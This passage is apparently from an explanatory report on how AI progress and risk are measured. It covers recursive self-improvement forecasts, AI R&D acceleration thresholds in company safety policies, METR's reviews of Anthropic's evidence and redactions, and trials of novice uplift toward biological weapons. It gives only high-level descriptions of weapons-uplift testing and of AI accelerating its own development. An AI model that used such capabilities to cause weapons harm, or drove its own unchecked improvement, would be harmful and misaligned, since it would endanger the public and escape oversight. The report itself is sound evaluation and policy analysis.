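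A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that if the chart were mainly driving investment in self-improving AI, companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked plans would contain targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. The researcher added that AI companies cannot plan for the next horizon the way chip makers could plan for the next generation of chips. AI companies already believed in self-improving AI and were aiming for it, the researcher argued, so the public mostly learned from the chart what the companies already knew. To avoid encouraging a race, METR had published no leaderboard and had not coloured the points on its chart by company. Someone from one of the companies agreed that they had their own reasons to care about long tasks, and said that METR's benchmark was not one of them.

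Both of these sources have an interest in the answer, and company plans are secret, so the absence of leaked targets is weak evidence that none exist. The dates are more useful. METR's faster trend begins with models from 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also began rising faster early that year. The chart appeared in March 2025, too late to have started the acceleration, though it could have helped sustain it.

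The Sequoia essay is the best evidence available for that, and it shows only that investors used the chart to make their case. Nobody has identified an investment that depended on the chart or a training plan built around it. In MacKenzie's terms, people plainly use the measure, and their use may have had some effect on funding, but there is no good evidence that it has made AI progress follow the chart's trend line. A company document that set a target for METR's time horizon, in hours, would change that assessment.

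## Faster AI research: from forecasting models to Anthropic's risk threshold

AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that an AI able to do all of a company's programming would speed up AI research, which would then produce better AI sooner. The statistician I. J. Good described a similar process in 1965, when he wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built a numerical model of the process in 2023. By 2026 Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for AI R&D acceleration, which means faster AI progress as a result of using AI to do AI research.

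### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive work to all of it, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. One input to his model is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do everything, which he put at about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Another is how much less compute an AI that can do only 20 percent of the work would need, and his best guess was 10,000 times less. Other inputs are how quickly companies raise their spending and how much chips and algorithms improve for a given amount of research.

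The model runs in small time steps. In each step, spending, chips and algorithms determine how much effective compute the largest affordable training run can use, and that amount determines the share of tasks AI can do. AI then adds to the work people do, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms, so the next step starts with more research and more money than it would have without AI.

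A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings, so crossing the gap would take about ten years at the 1.3 doublings a year that Cotra had assumed for after 2025. Davidson's median was about three years, because growth in his model speeds up as AI takes over research and investors respond to its success. The result depends heavily on the size of the gap, for which Davidson had only indirect evidence, since no AI in 2023 could do 20 percent of cognitive work.

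How far the loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson used a rule from the economics of innovation:

doublings of efficiency = r × doublings of total research,

where total research is everything the field has done so far and r is a constant estimated from past progress. Suppose AI does all the research on algorithms with a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the algorithms' efficiency doubles the amount of AI research. If r is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent more time and progress slows down. Estimates of r are too uncertain to rule out either value.

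### Why doubled productivity does not double progress

The same rule shows why doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. Imagine a field that has done ten years of research at a constant pace. Over the next five years at that pace, its total grows from 10 to 15, which is 0.58 doublings. If researchers become twice as productive, the total instead grows from 10 to 20, which is one doubling. They do twice as much research but make only 1.7 times as much progress.

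AI also speeds up some parts of the job more than others. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55 percent as long, so the researcher works only 1.8 times as fast. Experiments need chips too, so a faster programmer may spend more time waiting for them.

Some progress also comes from larger training runs, which depend on money and chip factories as well as research. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, for a ninefold total. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of growth into one, for a total of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is normally three years of growth. Algorithmic progress must therefore triple for overall progress to double. If algorithmic progress only doubles, algorithms improve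 ninefold and the total is 27-fold, or 1.5 times the normal rate of progress.

### From one junior researcher to a doubled rate

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. AI R&D-5, the higher one, was the thousandfold growth in effective compute within a year. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. For a model at that level, Anthropic required stronger security against theft and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

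AI that does most of everyone's programming could greatly accelerate research without being able to do anyone's whole job. Whether AI could replace a junior employee is therefore a poor measure of how much it speeds up research, though managers can easily picture such a replacement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, covers that possibility. It gives two ways to reach the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost. Alternatively, Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The second test also requires it to be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing, accounts for much of the doubling.

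Nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved without help from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds a second comparison, with the fastest progress Anthropic had seen over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to" bring even greater acceleration, whereas the April version used "could". The added comparison uses a measurable rate, but both changes make the threshold harder to reach.

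The threshold is meant to cover research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" and probably suits current models. Anthropic also argues that faster AI research could quickly lead to dangerous abilities in all the other fields. That is a better reason than convenience, but it doesn't show that AI will transform AI research first. If models became very good at designing weapons before then, this test could miss it.

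Davidson's influence on the policy is plausible but undocumented. He worked at Open Philanthropy under Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. The policy also warns that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and a company looking for the easiest measure would more likely have chosen productivity. But economists had long made the same distinction, and Anthropic gives no source for it.

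OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use both the replacement of researchers and the speed of progress:

| Policy | Replacing researchers | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | An entry-level remote researcher | Two average years of effective scaling in one |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of their cost | Twice the earlier rate |
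| OpenAI, 2025 | "High": the equivalent of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher; "Critical": a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Any team of its AI researchers, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. It is also easier to observe, because dates show how much time separated two models, although someone still has to judge whether the second counts as a full generation ahead.

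### Asking the staff

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The company asked them whether the model could take over such a job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the risk. The most reassuring answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people give any percentage.

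Five employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it worried that contacting only the people whose answers implied a higher risk could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

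The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees could see from its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a higher safety level applied. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR also had a more basic objection. AI that could not replace researchers might still accelerate progress enormously by doing all the programming, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the overall direction. The second test in Anthropic's policy would cover this, but a survey about replacing a junior employee would not.

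METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic had reached a reasonable conclusion on inadequate evidence. A similar survey could be just as reassuring about a model much closer to the threshold.

### Timing developers and counting code

METR distrusted the survey partly because its own randomised trial in 2025 had shown how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. They had actually taken 19 percent longer with AI,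 with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer.

The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code unusually well, so it can't be used to estimate the speed of AI research in late 2026. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. In that experiment, developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

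*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that these figures probably understate the benefit of AI. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. A randomised trial needs developers who will give up AI for some of their tasks, so this design works less well as AI becomes more useful.

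Companies can measure how much code their engineers produce without asking anyone to stop using AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing only for himself, argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies that AI at least doubled what each researcher gets done. Suppose non-coding work used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if writing code took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, and so would produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers can make use of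 more code per project than this model assumes.

The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's note described a team that could easily test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. If much of the extra code tests ideas that researchers would once have rejected without testing, the eightfold increase is weak evidence of greater research output and even weaker evidence of faster AI progress.

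### Building a capabilities index

Another approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. A single benchmark is unsuitable because it saturates, so Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is again item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = logistic(a × (C − D)),

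where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the score rises with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together.

Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks, with difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73 percent on the easier benchmark and 27 percent on the harder one. On the easier benchmark, a model with a capability of 180 should score 98 percent, and a model with a capability of 190 should score 99 percent. Random error can easily hide a difference of one percentage point, so only the hardest benchmarks can separate the strongest models. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends further above the score than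 below it, as one would expect when few tests are hard enough to set an upper limit.

As with time horizons, nobody knows whether equal steps on the scale are equal improvements, which matters when someone claims that progress has doubled. The logistic formula only assumes that they are. The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it, and benchmarks tend to have questions with clear answers.

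According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The cause was evidently something other than AI doing research, so an acceleration in the index can't by itself show that AI caused it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR used Anthropic's version of this index, the AECI, in its most detailed study of AI R&D acceleration. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, by Bot Mutiny (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

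METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline period begins at about the time of the earlier acceleration, so it already includes most of that acceleration. Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

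From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader because performance on messier work might have improved at a different rate.

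In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains that public models alone might show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. If the index normally rises ten points a year and rose 19 in the latest year, that could be a lasting increase in speed, or ordinary progress plus a single jump of nine points. Only later models can show which it was. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump harder to believe.

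METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, while other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

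These figures leave it unclear whether Anthropic is above or below its threshold. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one. AI has then made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 / 1.18). The July policy requires progress to be at least twice both this hypothetical rate and the fastest past rate. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's progress is almost twice the fastest past rate but falls short of twice the rate without AI. But AI was already helping during the baseline period, so the rate without it may be lower than this calculation assumes, and the margins of error are large enough to change the result of either comparison.

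Based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether this happens depends on the conditions in Davidson's model, especially how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether researchers run short of chips for experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

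Outsiders cannot check that finding, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR had more freedom to publish than in the February review, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication. This time, METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

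Readers still have to trust METR's judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

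### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also examined what Anthropic had told the public that summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered months when its staff were already using AI for a large majority of the code added to its main software. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It also said it was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

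Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less clear-cut. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

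The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A threshold makes this kind of misunderstanding easy, because 1.97 and 1.2 both count as "not yet" even though they call for very different preparations.

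### Crossing a threshold by forecast

Anthropic changed its public position within days of METR's two reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes an earlier amendment to the company's stock-market prospectus, which warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

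The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress. That wording was already in the April version, so Anthropic did not add it to justify the November decision. Counting expected progress also makes sense because a yearly average lags behind sudden changes. If the rate of progress doubled overnight, the average over the previous year would be only 1.5 times normal after six months and would take a full year to reach twice normal. A company that waited for the observed rate to catch up would lose much of the time it needed to improve its security.

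A forecast gives more warning than a test but is harder to check. Other people can repeat a test that a model fails, but when a company expects its progress to double, the evidence includes its plans, its unreleased models and its judgement about how they will turn out. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the details, so the public knows that Anthropic has made a prediction, but not how large an acceleration it expects or by when.

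Anthropic's incentives are also mixed. It was about to sell shares, and hiding a threshold it expected to meet could have misled investors, but some investors would have welcomed faster progress. Meeting the threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once would have. Under the 2025 policy, a model that reached the higher threshold for AI research needed security able to stop states from stealing it. The 2026 policy recommends comparably strong protection for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own. It promises more specific steps, such as keeping and analysing comprehensive logs of its AI development work and running ambitious security projects.

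Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The November determination concerned future models and the company's rate of progress, and Anthropic had said the day before that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The policy's wording does not make clear whether the determination alone would require an outside review.

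Anthropic could make its forecast testable without revealing how it trains its models. It could publish the AECI score it expects its best model to reach by a given date, along with the score it would expect if progress had continued at the old rate. By late 2027, outsiders could compare both with the actual result. The comparison would depend on new benchmarks hard enough to keep the index from saturating.

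## Weapons uplift and social harm: measures with other origins

Forecasting influenced the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy much less than it influenced the policy's threshold for AI research. The weapons thresholds depend on uplift, the difference that AI makes to what people can do. Tests for social harms such as discrimination and misinformation did not grow out of forecasting. Yet companies set thresholds for weapons and mostly leave social harms out of their safety policies. If the forecasters' vocabulary decided what companies measure, companies would have neglected both.

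### An attacker, a task and a baseline

To measure uplift, a tester first has to define the attacker, the attacker's goal and the help available without the AI system. The attacker in Anthropic's 2025 threshold has a basic technical background, enough money and up to a year to obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic compares what this person could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023.

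Definitions like this come from threat modelling, the security practice of asking who might attack, how, and what currently stops them. Forecasters had some influence, since Anthropic lists "input from expert forecasters" among its reasons for prioritising certain capabilities, along with commissioned research, specialists and talks with other companies. But the weapons threshold contains no quantity that forecasters extrapolate. It describes a change in what people can do, which nobody can infer from a model's training compute or time horizon.

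The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy limits the first threshold to chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A second threshold concerns new kinds of weapon that could be as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this second threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

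Anthropic set the baseline at 2023 to see how much risk current models add, and conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Researchers cannot give a control group the internet as it was in 2023. But a baseline that moves with the state of the art hides gradual change. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 10 percent over the previous model. Each increase looks small, but after eight releases the chance has more than doubled.

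### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks chosen to stand in for dangerous work. Of these, 77 participants, chosen at random, had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

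Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62). Because only nine people succeeded, the results are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

The trial showed some signs of a benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored, more of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but the trial is only weak evidence that they gave no help.

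Specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group in this study would succeed. The researchers had assumed even higher rates when they chose the number of participants, so the trial was too small. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had only 156 hours (39 four-hour sessions), while Anthropic's imagined attacker has a working year, or roughly 2,000 hours.

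Hong and colleagues suspected that text is a poor way to teach hands-on skills, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that frequent wrong advice from the models was another cause. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed a planning step that needed only a computer, but only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 completed the task. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, about twice what the original count implied. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

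Uplift was already much larger on work that needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, takes the two studies together as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

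### Why uplift has no trend line

To plot uplift over time, a forecaster would need studies that measure the same thing. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) complain that existing studies differ in their definition of a non-expert, the threats they cover, and their baselines. The team, mostly from Amazon, had 527 non-experts write hypothetical attack plans, some with an unreleased model and some with only internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model.

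Amazon's researchers counted uplift as real only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Of the four weapons domains, only radiological weapons met all these criteria, but in every domain experts rated between 19 and 69 percent of the sampled work as expert-level instruction. A test of the model alone would have flagged all four. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, a repeat of the uplift test found no uplift above the threshold.

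The choice of baseline can also make a result hard to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory task. Half used the Beam model and half used a rival model, Kimi K3. Nobody worked without AI. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and the difference was not statistically significant. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. That is fair for the 17, because people who scored zero gained nothing from the models. Without an internet-only group, nobody can tell whether the models helped the other three, and a security analyst would worry most about the few who succeed.

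| Threshold or study | Who gets help | Compared with | Time allowed | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 threshold | People with basic technical education | Online resources of 2023 | Up to a year | Obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory novices | Internet without AI | 156 hours | Completed laboratory tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology novices | Internet without AI | Up to 13 hours | Correct answers |
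| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts, mostly with some coursework | Internet search | One or two planning sessions | Experts' grades for a plan |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Novices | Another AI model | 5 hours | Score for a plan |

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend putting such results on one scale:

uplift ratio = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI).

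The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on how hard the task is. In one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, 55 percent of the internet group succeeded, so no AI system could have raised the ratio above 1.8. If nobody succeeds without AI, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a warning of a new capability, though in a small study it could result from one participant's luck.

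Even one company's ratios can't always be compared directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gives a ratio of 2.5 for drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. Its card for Opus 4.5, released half a year later, gives 1.97, but for a different task. Opus 4 had scored 1.82 on that task, so the drop from 2.5 to 1.97 doesn't show that the newer model was less dangerous.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety testers still rarely measure uplift. Most tests score the model alone, ask people to judge its answers, or stop once a tester gets it to produce something harmful. The researchers list nine public evaluations in which people used AI for harmful tasks. Four don't give the number of participants, and only one released its data. The studies by Hong, Zhang and Gupta, which are not on the list, improve the record considerably, but there are still few such studies.

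Human trials take months, while new models appear much faster. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended and the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, with human trials as occasional checks. Forecasters could then extrapolate uplift. So far there are too few comparable trials to fit such a model, and the laboratory trial suggests that benchmarks exaggerate how much help novices get.

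Uplift studies can also underestimate what AI makes possible. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a novice who handed the model the whole problem might have done better. Because uplift assumes a person with harmful aims, it also leaves out propensity, which is what a system tends to do when free to choose.

### The model, the user and the wider system

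Social harms also depend on people. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. Capability tests cover the model and its technical parts, including its training data. Human interaction tests cover what happens when people use it, and systemic impact tests cover its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

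A capability test for misinformation, for example, can measure how often a model makes false statements, but a model that rarely makes them could still do damage if millions of people trusted it too much. Researchers need experiments with users to find out whether the statements mislead anyone, because that depends on who reads them and whether the product labels them as machine-made. The effect on public trust in the news also depends on things like the strength of fact-checking institutions, so measuring it would require studying a whole society.

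The team collected every evaluation of social and ethical risks from generative AI that its members and reviewers knew of by October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and the team called evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact "rare". Even the capability evaluations had narrow coverage. Three quarters of the evaluations covered only text, and none covered video. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, about one in six tested for links between occupations and just two genders.

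Uplift studies belong to the human interaction layer because they measure what a person can do with a model. So when the feared harm was from weapons, safety researchers did learn to run expensive tests with people, and companies helped pay for them.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large count of evaluations, sorts them into seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but they cannot find out for themselves what a training run cost or where the data came from.

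Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society that depend on how someone deploys a model, because a developer can't test for every use in advance. As a result, their survey, the largest recent one of social impact evaluation, can't be used to tell whether the outer two layers have received more attention since 2023.

### Two outside criticisms and some replies

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, explain the field's priorities by its social history. They describe overlapping communities interested in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good) and in longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly). In their account, these communities merged into one that produces its own knowledge and recruits its own members. They study how this happens in online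 forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government.

This claim is broader than the claim that forecasters' terms shaped safety tests, because it treats forecasting as one of several ways a shared set of moral concerns influenced those tests. The grants, advisers and job moves around Open Philanthropy fit it well. The concerns could still be right, since a small, close-knit group can be right about pandemics. The line between insiders and critics is also not very sharp. Weidinger and colleagues, who made one of the most detailed cases for studying social harm, all worked at Google DeepMind.

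In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to the choice of what to measure. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the diffusion of those products through the economy. Benchmarks mostly track methods, but the effects on society depend on diffusion, which they expect to take decades because organisations and laws change slowly. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, though the results implied that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They would put more effort into monitoring how people use AI and what goes wrong. They worry more about inequality, concentrated power and the loss of social trust than about a sudden catastrophe.

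GDPval objects to measuring adoption because adoption lags behind ability. The objection is strong for weapons, since a single successful attacker would hardly register in figures on working hours, and a warning after the attack would be useless. It is weaker for harms that grow through ordinary use, such as dependence on chatbots or the loss of entry-level jobs. The number of users and how they use the system are part of these harms, so a capability test cannot replace data on use.

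Safety researchers have also accepted much of the criticism in principle. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls assessing and forecasting AI's effects on society "one of the most central goals of risk assessments". It recommends field tests and studies of usage data, and says the work is very hard because it concerns complex systems and a future nobody has seen. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR contributed to the document. But it is a research agenda and doesn't commit anyone to running the tests, and the reporting that Reuel and colleagues examined was still thin later that year.

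Anthropic addresses catastrophic risks in its safety policy, and other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. This division is reasonable, but the safety policy sets out levels of weapons capability and the corresponding protections in advance, and has no equivalent for discrimination or job losses.

### Persuasion as a test case

Highly persuasive AI could cause social or catastrophic harm, depending on who uses it and on how many people. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised the risk but left it out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". The same footnote links to the company's research on measuring how persuasive its models are, so Anthropic could measure persuasion but apparently had no agreed account of how much would be dangerous.

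A model that changes opinions by a few percent might decide an election or have no effect on it, and an experiment with paid volunteers would not show which. But Anthropic kept its weapons threshold despite comparable uncertainty, admitting that it was unsure how to choose a specific level. It also had a separate list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no clear threshold yet. Persuasion would have fit that description, but the only entry was cyberattacks.

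OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks in its 2023 framework, then dropped it from the 2025 version. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still has no threshold for persuasion. All three companies had used effective compute, a forecasting concept, in their policies, but they treated persuasion differently.

### Why companies measured one harm and not another

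Vocabulary explains little of this pattern. Neither "uplift" nor "bias" is a forecasting term, but uplift became the basis for thresholds and for trials with hundreds of people.

Difficulty explains part of it, since nobody knows how to isolate the effect of one model on public trust, and both Weidinger's team and the Singapore group describe such work as hard. But a trial of weapons uplift takes months, a laboratory and scores of volunteers, which contradicts the rival explanation that evaluators choose whatever is easiest to count. Developers can record the electricity that a training run uses far more easily, yet they have been reporting less about environmental impact.

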